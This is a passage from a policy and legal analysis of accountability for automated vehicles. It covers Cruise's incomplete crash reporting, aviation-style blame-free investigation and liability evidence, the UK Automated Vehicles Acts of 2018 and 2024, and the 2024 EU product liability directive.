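Cruise's engineers quickly diagnosed the software fault from the data. By noon on 3 October they had charted the car's movements after the impact. Cruise later told NHTSA that a software update would have kept the car stationary in the same crash. Exponent also used the logs to separate the misread collision from the map error, which engineers could correct independently. Koopman suggests a simpler safeguard, making a car that has hit a pedestrian wait until a remote human confirms that it can move. That would work even when the software misjudges where the person is, provided it recognises that it may have hit someone.

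Cruise's lack of candour also affected safety, and better recording would not have fixed it. At a 12:40 p.m. meeting on 3 October, the safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it because they considered the crash extremely rare and the fleet's overall record good. They may have been right about the odds, but the cars kept driving in San Francisco with the fault for three more weeks. The DMV had the power to overrule them, but did not know at the time that there was a decision to make about grounding the fleet.

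Quinn Emanuel recommended that every crash report be approved by a regulatory lawyer and either a senior engineer or the chief safety officer. This would make particular people answerable for omissions. Britain has gone further by making it an offence to withhold certain safety information. Regulators could also require companies to send crash footage automatically. NHTSA learned about the dragging from the video, despite the omissions in the written report. But its staff would need time to watch far more videos, especially if the rule covered near misses. NHTSA's investigation of Cruise identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, only five of which were collisions.

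## Aviation: flight recorders, investigation without blame, and a cut in liability

The state and federal regulators that Cruise briefed in October 2023 could fine the company or restrict its business, so its staff had a reason to say as little as possible. The main investigators of an air crash have no such powers. Their only job is to prevent future crashes, and courts and regulators deal with fault separately. People who call for a "black box" in cars are borrowing only one part of this system.

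### Recorders and the people who control them

An airliner carries two crash-protected recorders. The flight data recorder keeps at least 25 hours of readings such as speed, altitude and the position of the controls. On many aircraft, the cockpit voice recorder keeps only the last two hours of the crew's conversation, which can be too little. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, nobody pulled the voice recorder's circuit breaker straight after landing, so the recorder kept running and erased the relevant audio (Cookson, 2025).

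*Annex 13* (2024), published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the rules for investigations. ICAO's members must follow its standards or give notice that their own rules differ. Each country must have an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulator. The investigator in charge has unrestricted control over the wreckage and the recorders. If a court also wants a recorder, ICAO suggests that a court official carry it to the laboratory, so that the court keeps custody while the investigators read it. The manufacturer can propose advisers, who see the evidence but may not reveal findings without permission.

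Under Annex 13, the purpose of an accident investigation is not "to apportion blame or liability". Investigators still look for causes, and they count something as a contributing factor if its absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. By that definition, switching off Volvo's emergency brake contributed to the Tempe crash even if the brake would only have slowed the car. Kacianka and Pretschner's true-or-false model did not cover this case.

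ICAO built this system slowly. It published the first edition in 1951, gave some records protected status in the 1970s, and called for investigations to be separate from court proceedings in 1994. It made an independent investigation authority a standard only in 2016. National laws have lagged behind. According to slides published by SKYbrary (2020), an aviation safety website, worldwide implementation of laws against disclosing cockpit voice and image recordings was 49 per cent in October 2020.

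### What a court can still use

Section 1154(b) of *Title 49* of the U.S. Code keeps every part of an NTSB accident report out of civil suits for damages. Most of the underlying facts remain available, because the bar covers only the NTSB's conclusions. The NTSB's *Testimony of Board Employees* (2011) explains that Congress wanted to keep the agency out of lawsuits and to stop it from having too much influence on them.

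| Material | Can someone suing for damages use it? |
|---|---|
| The NTSB's accident report, including the probable cause | No |
| Investigators' factual reports | Yes |
| An investigator's first-hand observations | Yes, in a deposition or written answers, if the facts are not reasonably available elsewhere |
| An investigator's opinions | No |
| Readings from the flight data recorder | Yes, since the special limits cover only voice and video |
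| Unreleased voice and video recordings | Only if a judge reviews them privately and finds that a fair trial requires them |

If Elaine Herzberg's family had sued Uber, they could have used a factual report on how the software classified her, but not the NTSB's finding that Uber's oversight was weak.

In 2000, Congress extended the limits on voice and video to "surface vehicle" recorders. A court might apply that wording to a robotaxi's cameras in a crash that the NTSB investigates. An injured pedestrian could then find it harder to get the video than if the NTSB had not investigated.

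### Whether fear of liability keeps people quiet

The usual defence of these restrictions is that people tell investigators less if they fear a lawsuit or prosecution. ICAO warns that if authorities use protected records for other purposes, people may stop speaking openly and safety will suffer. It therefore protects witness statements, private medical information and investigators' analysis as well as cockpit recordings. A national authority can release them only if it decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2015/2338* (2015) lets an airline use its crew's voice recordings only with their consent and only to maintain or improve safety.

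Injured people also need to know what happened, and secrecy can protect a careless company as well as a frightened pilot. In aviation, investigators hear the candid account, while claimants get the factual material and hire experts to interpret it. This works well after an airliner crash, when the families of 150 passengers can share the cost of experts, but much less well for a cyclist with a broken wrist, who may be unable to afford to have experts repeat an analysis that a public agency has already done.

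The separation is also incomplete. Investigators can include protected statements in their final report if these are relevant to the analysis, so a witness's admission of a mistake may still be published. The US bar on using accident reports as evidence covers only civil suits for damages, so it protects a company facing a claim more than an employee facing prosecution, though NTSB staff may not give opinions in criminal cases either. The argument about candour is plausible, but ICAO presents it as a risk and doesn't measure how much people hold back.

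American courts use a similar device to encourage repairs. *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures*, one of the Federal Rules of Evidence, prevents a claimant from using a later safety improvement to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Without the rule, a company might delay a fix for fear that a jury would treat it as an admission of fault. For example, if the woman dragged by Cruise's robotaxi had taken the company to trial in federal court, she could not have used its later software update to prove that the old software was defective. But if Cruise had claimed that a safer design was impossible, the court could have admitted the update to rebut that claim.

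The rule protects only changes made after the injury in question. If a company updates its software in June because of a crash in May, somebody hurt in July can use the update as evidence. This matters more for automated cars than for most products, because a fleet's software can change many times between crashes.

### Autopilots and the moral crumple zone

Blame-free investigation has not stopped people from blaming pilots. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) traced the technical, social and legal history of aircraft autopilots and cruise control in cars. They found that attention stayed on human responsibility even as machines took over more of the work. They thought driverless cars were unlikely to cause a legal crisis because the law had coped with automation before, mostly by continuing to hold the human responsible. According to the University of Waterloo's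 *Why blame humans?*, US aviation regulations make pilots legally responsible for an aircraft even while software is flying it, and courts have consistently upheld this.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases where a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses to protect the people inside. Air France flight 447 is a well-known example. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. Flying by hand with unreliable readings, the crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious mistakes, but the design meant they had to take over without warning in conditions they had seldom practised.

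The Tempe safety driver, the only person convicted over Herzberg's death, fits the description fairly well. George McGee, who was reaching for his phone with his foot on the accelerator, fits it less well, and the jury in his case blamed the manufacturer too. Whether somebody deserves blame depends on how much control they had, so the label alone can't settle it. A good recorder can help establish how much control they had by showing when the system prompted the person to take over and how long they had to respond. Elish told MIT Technology Review that regulators should also consider whether the role a company gives its safety drivers is reasonable.

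Removing the driver removes the most obvious person to blame, but blame could easily fall on someone else, such as a remote assistant who confirmed a manoeuvre from a poor video feed or a pedestrian who crossed against the light.

### The 1994 cut in aircraft makers' liability

Aviation also offers evidence on what happens when manufacturers stop being liable. American makers of small private aircraft used to face lawsuits over planes they had built half a century earlier. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended product liability claims against manufacturers for aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once the aircraft were 18 years old. Roughly two-thirds of the fleet was already that old.

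In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) used the age limit to test whether the right to sue had made pilots and owners less careful. A cut in liability normally affects both makers and owners, because makers who owe less may build less safely while owners who can't sue may take more care. But a maker can't redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so if accidents changed when its liability ended, people had probably changed how they used the plane.

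Suppose, with invented figures, that a $300 inspection prevents $500 of expected crash losses. If the maker has to pay 60 per cent of those losses, the inspection saves the owner only $200, so the owner skips it. If the maker owes nothing, the inspection saves the owner the full $500, so the owner has the plane inspected.

Helland and Tabarrok combined federal registration and accident records from 1982 to 2003, covering more than 210,000 aircraft. Because accidents are rare, they sampled 10,000 aircraft that had been in an accident and 10,000 that had not, then weighted the two groups to match the whole fleet. They compared how accident risk changed after 1994 for aircraft over 18 years old and for younger ones, allowing for model, use, year of manufacture and the ordinary effects of age. By their preferred estimate, the yearly chance of an accident fell by 0.084 percentage points from a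 base of 0.74 per cent, a drop of about 11 per cent.

| Test | Change in the yearly chance of an accident |
|---|---|
| Before and after 1994, assuming a straight-line effect of age | −19% |
| The same, with more flexible assumptions about age | −10% to −12% |
| Aircraft turning 18 after the Act | −6.5% to −11.6% |
| Only aircraft aged 17 and 19 | About −15%, not statistically significant |
| An imaginary Act in 1987 | Slight rise, not statistically significant |

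The last test is useful because a fall after an imaginary law would have suggested that something other than liability was the cause. The main estimate in the version published in 2012 was a 13.6 per cent fall, according to Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

Helland and Tabarrok attribute the fall to changes in how people flew. The share of older aircraft in active use dropped by about 5 per cent, and owners flew them much less at night. To measure precautions, they looked at accidents that officials had blamed on weather alone, because these should happen to careful and careless pilots about equally. In these accidents, the share of recorded precautions that pilots and owners had taken, such as wearing seat belts and filing flight plans, was about 10 per cent higher after the Act.

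### How far to trust the result

The study counts accidents per aircraft per year without adjusting for hours flown, so some of the fall reflects less flying, which is a loss to the people who would have flown. When Helland and Tabarrok plotted accidents per hour flown, they saw at most a slight decline among the older aircraft.

It is also unclear which accidents the Act prevented. In the 2008 paper, only minor accidents fell, by nearly 100 per cent, which the economists considered too large a drop. Minor accidents made up 12 per cent of the total. The paper also suggests that the Act would have prevented 58 deaths in a year like 1993, which is hard to believe if serious accidents didn't decline. Tabarrok's later post describes a fall in both minor and major accidents that didn't involve mechanical failure, so the pattern seems to have changed between versions.

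A related difficulty with the explanation is that losing the right to sue should matter most for serious crashes, because the right is worth most after them. Helland and Tabarrok reply that pilots already had strong reasons to avoid a crash that might kill them. That is sensible, but it doesn't explain why losing the right to sue would nearly eliminate minor accidents.

*Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) found another way that liability had reduced safety. Manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775 per cent between 1976 and 1986, which cut sales of new aircraft by 90 per cent. People kept flying old ones, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent between 1981 and 2000. This is an actual case of the over-deterrence that Abraham and Rabin played down for automated cars. The finding depends on lawsuits having caused the collapse in sales,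 an explanation that manufacturers promoted and some critics dispute. But production did recover after the Act, and Cessna started building small aircraft again.

Neither result shows that makers build equally safe products without liability. Helland and Tabarrok's method relies on each aircraft's design already being fixed, so it can't measure how liability affects design, which is the main question for automated cars.

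### What would carry over to a car with no driver

Tabarrok defends the Act on the grounds that pilots and owners could prevent accidents more cheaply than the makers of old aircraft could. Pilots' associations lobbied for it even though their members would lose the right to sue. For robotaxis, the same reasoning supports keeping the company liable. A passenger can't choose a safer route through a junction or refuse to drive at night, so the company is nearly always the party that can prevent a crash most cheaply.

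An age limit on liability would also work differently for automated cars, because a car company can change the software in an old car overnight, while an aircraft maker has little control over a plane it sold in 1976. Ending the car company's liability after 18 years would remove one of its reasons to keep updating that software. The aviation evidence applies better to private owners of automated cars, who may have to clean sensors or install updates, and to drivers using Level 2 assistance.

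Independent investigation is easier to adapt to road vehicles, and British law already provides for inspectors to investigate automated vehicle incidents. With no driver to interview, these investigators would need engineers, managers and remote staff to speak candidly. ICAO has begun to deal with a similar problem in remotely piloted aircraft. Annex 13 applies to certain aircraft of this kind from 26 November 2026, and the investigator's control extends to the remote pilot's station and the data link. A road investigator would need the same access to a robotaxi company's remote assistance centre.

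The practical differences are larger:

| | Aviation | Roads |
|---|---|---|
| Number of crashes | 1,778 in Helland and Tabarrok's US data for 1993 | About six million reported to US police each year |
| Number of makers | Three major US makers of small aircraft before the Act | Dozens of car companies, plus software and sensor suppliers |
| Cost of an investigation | Often small beside the loss | Often greater than the loss |
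| Control of the data | The investigator takes charge of the recorder | The car's owner owns the EDR data, while the company may hold the rest |

Most of those six million crashes involve no automation. But if automated cars did half the driving and crashed a tenth as often as humans, they would still have about 300,000 crashes a year. The NTSB took 20 months to investigate the Tempe crash. If each investigation cost $100,000 (an illustrative figure), investigating every crash would cost $30 billion a year.

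Investigators would have to choose which crashes to investigate. Annex 13 already lets them decide how extensive an investigation should be based on the lessons they expect to learn. A small sample of crashes is more informative for automated cars, because every car running the same software may share a fault. One crash led Cruise to recall 950 cars. This advantage is weaker when there are many makers, since a fault in one company's software may reveal little about another's.

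A legislature could more easily fix the difference in who controls the data. It could give a road investigator the power to copy a company's records immediately, including those on its servers, and require the company to preserve them until the investigator has done so. Claimants whose crashes fell outside the sample would still need their own right to the data, because no public investigator would collect it.

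## The UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024: a named company answers for the driving

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires every authorised vehicle to have a named company that answers for how it drives. It also lets government inspectors demand a company's records and order it not to alter them. Most of the Act had not come into force by June 2026 and ministers still had to write much of the detail, so it can't yet provide evidence about safety.

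### The company and the operator

The transport secretary will authorise vehicles that pass a self-driving test. To pass, a vehicle must have a feature that lets it travel autonomously, safely and legally in specified places and conditions. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is monitoring it or the road to intervene immediately. This definition excludes Level 2 driver assistance.

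A statement of safety principles will guide decisions on what counts as safe. Ministers must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. A fleet could crash less often than the average human driver and still fall short of that standard, because the average includes crashes by people who were drunk, exhausted or texting. The Act doesn't specify how to measure careful and competent driving, a difficulty carmakers also raised about the UN's draft rules.

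Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity at all times, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, and a public register will name it. The entity has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the standard of the self-driving test, and it must be competent, reputable and financially sound. Regulators therefore don't have to work out which supplier to pursue.

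A robotaxi with nobody ready to drive also needs a licensed operator, which is responsible for detecting and dealing with problems during the journey. Suppose a robotaxi blocks a fire station because its software misread some traffic cones, and the operator's remote staff ignore the alert for 20 minutes. Both companies could face penalties. The self-driving entity avoids a penalty for the vehicle's traffic offence only if the operator's breach of its duties was the sole cause.

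### The user-in-charge

A person in position to take over the vehicle is the "user-in-charge" while the system drives. She can't be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives, so she commits no offence if it runs a red light. She still has a driver's other duties, such as having insurance.

After a takeover request, which the Act calls a transition demand, her immunity continues until a set period ends. The period must be long enough for her to prepare and take control, and the vehicle must keep driving safely until it ends. If she doesn't respond, the vehicle must deal with that safely, and she is still immune if its failure to do so leads to an offence.

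Under the Act, the human also remains immune just after taking over if the offence results from something the vehicle did earlier, unless her own driving after the handover was careless and contributed to it. A company therefore can't make her criminally liable by handing over control a second before impact. That could happen under China's draft law if it considers only who was driving at the time.

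The weakness is that, in a criminal trial, the person claiming immunity must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the takeover period hadn't ended. A DSSAD log would normally show both, but the company may hold it. If the log is missing, she may have little evidence beyond her own word.

### Offences about safety information

When an authorised vehicle breaks a traffic law, its self-driving entity faces civil penalties. Most of the new criminal offences for these companies concern what they tell the government. Stamp's *A Model of Proactive Regulation for Autonomous Digital Systems* reports that such offences had wide support when the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, consulted on them. The law firm Burges Salmon argued that they would help make up for regulators' lack of information and experience.

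Regulations will set out what information companies must collect and share, and for what purpose. They can require companies to share it with insurers as well as public authorities. The government can also demand specific documents, or require a company to take all reasonable steps to bring in a current or former worker for questioning, even one who lives abroad. Prosecutors generally can't use a worker's answers against that worker, except in cases about false information or obstruction.

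| Conduct | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|
| Failing to comply with a demand for information or an interview, or answering falsely | 2 years |
| Giving false or misleading safety information, or failing to give what the rules require | 5 years |
| Destroying, hiding or altering required safety information to keep it from the government | 5 years |
| Committing either of the five-year offences, where a death or serious injury follows from the kind of danger concealed | 14 years |

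The most serious offence applies only if accurate information could have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then killed or seriously injured someone. Suppose a company hides tests in which its cars failed to detect cyclists at dusk. The offence could apply if one of its cars then kills a cyclist at dusk, but not if the car kills a motorist at noon because of a brake fault.

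The basic offence is strict, as Cruise's report to NHTSA illustrates. The report left out the dragging of a pedestrian, which meets the Act's test of relevance because it would surely affect a reasonable observer's view of how safely the cars drove. Prosecutors would not need to show that Cruise meant to mislead. Cruise's defence would be to prove that it had taken all reasonable precautions, which would be difficult because the report was drafted by a paralegal who didn't know about the dragging.

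Individuals can also be guilty. Regulations may require a company to nominate a person responsible for its safety information. If the company commits an information offence, the nominated person also commits it unless they prove they took all reasonable precautions to prevent it. A senior manager is guilty only if they consented to the offence or connived in it. A nominated person or senior manager who is guilty in this way has committed the basic offence, so the 14-year offence could apparently apply to them too.

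FiveAI, a British self-driving company, objected that senior managers can't know every part of such a complex system. The requirement of consent or connivance largely resolves this problem. A greater danger is that companies will nominate somebody too junior to insist on the truth. The Law Commissions wanted a senior person to sign the safety case, but the Act doesn't require the nominated person to be senior.

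### Penalties and suspension

The government can order a company to fix a problem, pay a penalty or make amends to road users. It can order amends for inconvenience as well as injury, and "users of roads" includes people carrying out statutory functions. If robotaxis blocked police on their way to a shooting, as they did in Austin, the government could presumably make the company compensate the police.

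Regulations will cap the penalties and may tie the cap to turnover. Tying it to turnover could keep the cap from being trivial for a large company, as California's daily maximum was for Cruise. For example, a cap of 2 per cent of turnover would be £10 million for a company with annual sales of £500 million. A company can't receive both a monetary penalty and a conviction under the five-year or 14-year offences for the same conduct, so officials may have to choose between a quick penalty and a slower prosecution.

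The transport secretary can suspend an authorisation if the vehicle breaks a traffic law, no longer passes the self-driving test or fails to meet a condition of its authorisation. Officials who only suspect one of these can suspend it temporarily while they investigate. They normally have to hear from the company first, but in an urgent case they can suspend immediately and hear from it afterwards. The company can appeal to a tribunal on the ground that the decision was unreasonable, which should protect it from having a whole fleet suspended over one illegal turn.

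### Inspectors who don't assign blame

The transport secretary must appoint inspectors to investigate incidents and reduce future risks. As in aviation, their job is not to establish blame or liability. They can require anyone to hand over information or leave evidence undisturbed, and can search premises, usually with a warrant. They can interview a witness before the police do, even one the police suspect of a crime.

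An event counts as an incident if it has the potential to cause damage, even if it arises only from an automated vehicle's presence on the road. Inspectors could therefore investigate a crash that an automated car caused without touching anything. But they don't have to investigate any particular incident, and there may be no recording of a near miss.

An inspector's report can't give an opinion on blame, but it may contain findings from which readers could infer it. Passing on information that inspectors have gathered is a crime unless the law permits it. Regulations will decide whether the reports are published and whether courts can use them, so an injured person can't yet know whether a report would help her claim. US law is clearer because it excludes the NTSB's reports from such claims.

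Stamp complains that Parliament weakened the Law Commissions' proposal for an independent investigator. The inspectors are civil servants, and the transport secretary sets their terms. That doesn't have to make the inspectors timid, since Britain's air accident investigators also belong to the Department for Transport. But the transport secretary will also authorise the vehicles, and an honest investigation might conclude that he or she should have refused to authorise one.

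### One claim under the 2018 Act

An earlier law, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, gives an injured person the simple route to compensation that these rules don't. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay for the injuries, and the victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was at fault. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever else is legally liable, such as the manufacturer.

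Suppose a car driving itself at 45 mph hits a cyclist at dusk. Her damages would be £80,000, but she had no lights and the court holds her 25 per cent responsible, so the insurer pays £60,000. Goudkamp, in *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI*, points out that the law tells courts to reduce the award as if she were suing somebody other than the insurer or owner, but doesn't say who that is. He suggests imagining that she is suing a human who drove the way the car did.

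| Stage of the claim | What the insurer or court must establish | Useful records | Who probably holds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cyclist claims | Whether the car was driving itself | Log of the system switching on and off | The car or its maker |
| The insurer reduces the payment | How far she was at fault | Images, police evidence | The maker and the police |
| The insurer considers the car's owner | Whether the owner skipped a safety-critical update | Update history and notices | The maker |
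| The insurer sues the maker | Whether the system was defective or the maker careless | Detected objects, software version, tests, earlier incidents | The maker |

One insurer covers both the car's driving and the human's, which removes most of the reason to argue about who was in control. Goudkamp identifies two exceptions, and the log matters most in these cases. If the human was driving, the cyclist has to prove carelessness, so an insurer that thinks she can't will say the human was driving. The insurer has the same incentive when the person in the driver's seat claims, because drivers can't normally claim for injuries they cause themselves.

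The insurer pays the cyclist the same amount even if the owner neglected an update. It may then recover the money from the owner if the policy allows it and the owner should have known the update was critical to safety.

Recovering the money from the maker is much harder because the 2018 Act doesn't make the maker liable for anything new. The insurer has to prove negligence or a defect under existing law, and it must start its claim within two years of settling the cyclist's. At 45 mph, a car braking hard needs about 29 metres to stop. If the data shows that the software detected the cyclist 60 metres away, it had about a second and a half to start braking and still stop in time. Its failure to brake would be good evidence of a defect. If the software first detected her at 20 metres, the insurer would need the maker's test results to show that it should have detected her sooner.

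Suppose the insurer would have a 70 per cent chance of winning with all this data, and the case would cost it £25,000. Its expected recovery is £42,000, so it sues. With only the car's speed and braking data, its chance might be 20 per cent and its expected recovery £12,000, so it drops the case. The cyclist gets her £60,000 either way, but if the insurer drops the case, the maker pays nothing and has less reason to fix the software.

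Goudkamp expects insurers to pursue other drivers more often than they pursue manufacturers. Other drivers have British insurers who can pay, while a manufacturer may be a foreign company within a complicated corporate group, and British product liability claims are expensive and seldom succeed. It is also uncertain whether software counts as a "product". If he is right, people who buy insurance will bear most of the cost of defective software.

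Insurers still have an advantage over individual claimants. A company that insures 50,000 cars of one model might see the same failure in 30 crashes and spread the cost of experts across those claims. It could also charge more to insure that model, which would put some pressure on the maker without a lawsuit. But the 2018 Act contains no rules on what data a vehicle must record, how long anyone must keep it or whether insurers can see it.

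*Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022), from the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, recommended designing vehicles so that investigators can explain the key decisions that preceded a collision or near miss. It also recommended that companies share safety data in a common format with regulators, other companies and crash investigators, but did not mention insurers as recipients. The government has since said it will consider making companies share data with insurers, according to Traffic Technology Today.

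### What was in force by June 2026

As of 12 June 2026, the parts of the 2024 Act that create the self-driving entity, the information offences, the user-in-charge and the inspectors were not yet in force. The law firm CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation.

The main part in operation by then was a permit scheme for automated taxi and bus services, which took effect in May 2026. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* describes it as part of the first significant operational step under the Act. The scheme gives pilot services a legal basis without requiring them to fit taxi and bus licensing rules. Local licensing authorities must consent to taxi-like services, but the law treats no answer within six weeks as consent.

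Pilots can therefore begin before most of the accountability rules exist. If a pilot robotaxi injured someone under the law as it stood in June, there would be no registered self-driving entity and no statutory inspector. The cyclist's route to compensation would be open only if the transport secretary had listed the vehicle under the 2018 Act. The permit can require the company to collect and share data, and the authority can suspend or withdraw it in circumstances set by regulations. But in June the fines for breaking permit conditions were not yet in force.

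The government was still working out the remaining rules. In *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework*, a call for evidence that closed in March 2026, the Department for Transport asked about subjects including data collection, penalties and incident investigation. It planned a further consultation, on draft rules, in the second half of the year, according to TransportXtra's *Self driving technology framework consultation launched*.

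A separate consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), sought views on a draft statement of ten safety principles and was due to close on 9 September. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the final statement before the transport secretary can authorise any vehicle.

### Whether duties set in advance resist capture

A company captures its regulator when it gains enough influence to turn the regulator away from the public interest. Stamp argues that duties set in advance resist capture better than liability imposed after harm. A company that can't sell its vehicles without authorisation has a commercial reason to hand over safety information. The law also sets everyone's responsibilities before a crash, when nobody yet knows which company or official will want to avoid blame.

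A regulator has the most leverage before launch, when it can refuse permission without stranding passengers or putting an existing service out of business. After the Tempe crash, by contrast, prosecutors had to decide whether to charge a company the state had welcomed. Stamp believes Arizona law would have allowed them to prosecute Uber, and blames their failure to do so on Uber's influence, a lack of technical expertise and their focus on the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez.

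Her use of the Tempe crash to support the British Act is less convincing. She argues that Vasquez would have been immune as a user-in-charge, and that Uber would have needed authorisation before testing. But a user-in-charge must be in an authorised vehicle, and a vehicle passes the self-driving test only if it can drive safely without someone watching the road, ready to intervene. Vasquez's job was to watch the road. The Act's new offence of using a vehicle without a driver or licensed oversight wouldn't have applied either, because she was in a position to take control. British law would probably have treated her as the ordinary driver of a test vehicle, with no immunity.

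The more general objection is that regulators know less than makers, which is one economic argument for relying on liability instead. Under the British Act, officials have to judge evidence the company selected about software its engineers understand much better. Officials could approve a bad system in good faith and then be reluctant to admit the mistake.

The company can also influence the rules. Ministers must consult the industry on the safety principles, and the government wants the industry to invest in Britain. During the Law Commissions' consultation, Waymo wanted developers to be able to document the methods they had chosen. Edge Case Research, a safety company, thought regulators should check that a maker had a coherent account of safety without dictating what that account was. Both positions were reasonable while the technology was changing quickly, but a regulator relies more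 on the company's own account when it specifies less.

Stamp accepts that capture is hard to detect and that a company might mislead a regulator without being caught before launch. She answers that the criminal offences still apply afterwards. They reduce the maker's advantage by making lying riskier, but they work by punishing it after the event. The Act therefore relies on both checks before launch and punishment afterwards, and crash records remain important because they can expose a false safety case.

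The offences also leave a gap when the regulator doesn't know what to ask. Giving misleading information is a crime, but withholding information is a crime only if a rule or formal demand required the company to provide it. Suppose engineers discover after authorisation that their cars sometimes mistake a child on a scooter for a litter bin. If no rule covers the discovery and nobody asks, the company can stay silent without committing either offence, as long as the omission doesn't make anything it tells the government misleading. Ministers could largely close the gap by requiring companies to promptly report any fault they find that could seriously injure someone.

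## The EU product liability directive: when the maker does not produce the records

Britain can imprison people who hide safety information from the government, while the European Union relies more on a remedy that an injured person can use in an ordinary lawsuit. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), if a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that its product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

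EU governments must write the directive into national law. It covers products that first go on sale or into commercial use from 9 December 2026, so no court has applied it yet. The original wording accidentally left out products that go on sale on 9 December itself, and the EU corrected it in May 2026.

### What changes from the 1985 directive

The 1985 directive (85/374/EEC) already made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. A claimant had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The new directive keeps these rules. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may expect or that the law requires, so the claimant doesn't have to present a safer alternative design, which many US states require.

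| | 1985 directive | 2024 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Not mentioned, so lawyers disputed its status | A product, whether it runs in the car or in the cloud |
| A defect that arises after sale | The maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose later | No escape if the cause was software or updates under the maker's control |
| Evidence that the maker holds | No rule on disclosure | Courts can order disclosure |
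| Proof of a defect | The claimant's job | Still the claimant's job, but courts presume a defect in certain situations |
| Small property losses | The first €500 excluded | Included |

The change in how the rules treat defects that arise after sale matters most for automated cars. Suppose a maker sends out an update in 2029 that makes its cars slower to recognise motorcyclists. Under the 1985 rules, it could argue that a car sold in 2027 had no defect when it left the factory. Under the new rules, it remains liable for as long as it can update the software. It is also liable if it fails to supply an update that the car needs to stay safe, but not if the owner refuses to install it.

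According to the recitals of the European Union's directive, which explain the law but don't bind courts by themselves, a maker also remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. On that reading, a company can't avoid liability by arguing that the car learned the behaviour on its own.

Cars sold before December 2026 stay under the 1985 rules unless somebody substantially modifies them. An update that added Level 3 driving to an older car could count as a substantial modification if the maker had not foreseen it in the original risk assessment. Under the recitals, the car would then be a new product from the day of the update.

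Claims under the directive normally expire ten years after the product goes on sale. If a car sold in 2027 hits someone in 2038, the victim has no claim under the directive, even if the maker sent the car a routine update the night before. This limit is hard to justify when the maker still controls the product, and the American age limit for aircraft would suit cars badly for the same reason.

### How a court gets at the evidence

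Under Article 9, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, so a claimant can't demand every company email about braking. But the company may have to compile data it already holds into new documents, and the court can require it to present the evidence in an understandable form. A defendant can also ask for the claimant's evidence, such as phone records that might show a pedestrian was texting.

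A maker cannot automatically withhold records because they contain trade secrets. The court has to consider the maker's interest in secrecy, but it can protect that interest by restricting who reads the documents, limiting who attends the hearing or releasing edited copies.

Article 10 sets out when the court must presume part of the claimant's case.

| Situation | What the court presumes | How a carmaker might rebut it |
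|---|---|---|
| The maker fails to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | Prove from other evidence, such as police measurements and software tests, that the car drove safely |
| The car breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | Show that the car was just as safe despite the breach |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use causes the harm | A defect | Show that somebody had tampered with the car |
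| The car is defective and the harm is typical of that defect | That the defect caused the harm | Show another cause, such as oil on the road |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Show that the claimant could have proved it, or that it is unlikely |

The presumption for excessive difficulty matters most for end-to-end software because it applies even when the maker has disclosed everything. A claimant could receive all of a neural network's internal states and still be unable to explain the crash. The recitals list machine learning, and the need to explain an AI system's inner workings, among the factors that can make proof too difficult. The claimant has to argue that the difficulty exists but doesn't have to prove it.

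The claimant must still show that a defect is likely, perhaps by showing that the car hit a clearly visible person in daylight without braking. The directive doesn't define "likely", so courts in 27 countries could easily require different amounts of evidence.

The directive does not specify how strong a rebuttal of the presumption must be. German procedure normally requires proof of the opposite to defeat a statutory presumption, so a maker there could not rebut it just by raising doubts. Article 11 offers separate defences, which the maker has to prove. The most important is the development-risk defence, which covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge available while the maker controlled the product.

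### A German crash, from victim to insurer to maker

In Germany, a road victim can usually get compensation before anyone investigates whether the vehicle was defective. The Road Traffic Act makes a vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, strictly liable for harm arising from its operation. If the victim is a pedestrian, the keeper can avoid all liability only by proving force majeure, though the pedestrian's own carelessness can reduce the award. The victim can claim directly from the keeper's compulsory insurer.

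A 2017 law extended the existing liability rules to Level 3 driving. Whoever switches on the driving system is still legally the driver, although under SAE's chart she is not driving. She may turn her attention away from the road, but she must stay alert enough to take over without delay if the system prompts her to or if it obviously can't handle the situation. The law also doubled the limit on strict liability for deaths and injuries, to €10 million per crash.

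The car must record the time and its position whenever control passes between the human and the system, the system asks the human to take over, or the system malfunctions. The keeper must arrange for these data to be given to an injured person who can show that she needs them for a claim. The law requires the data to be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident.

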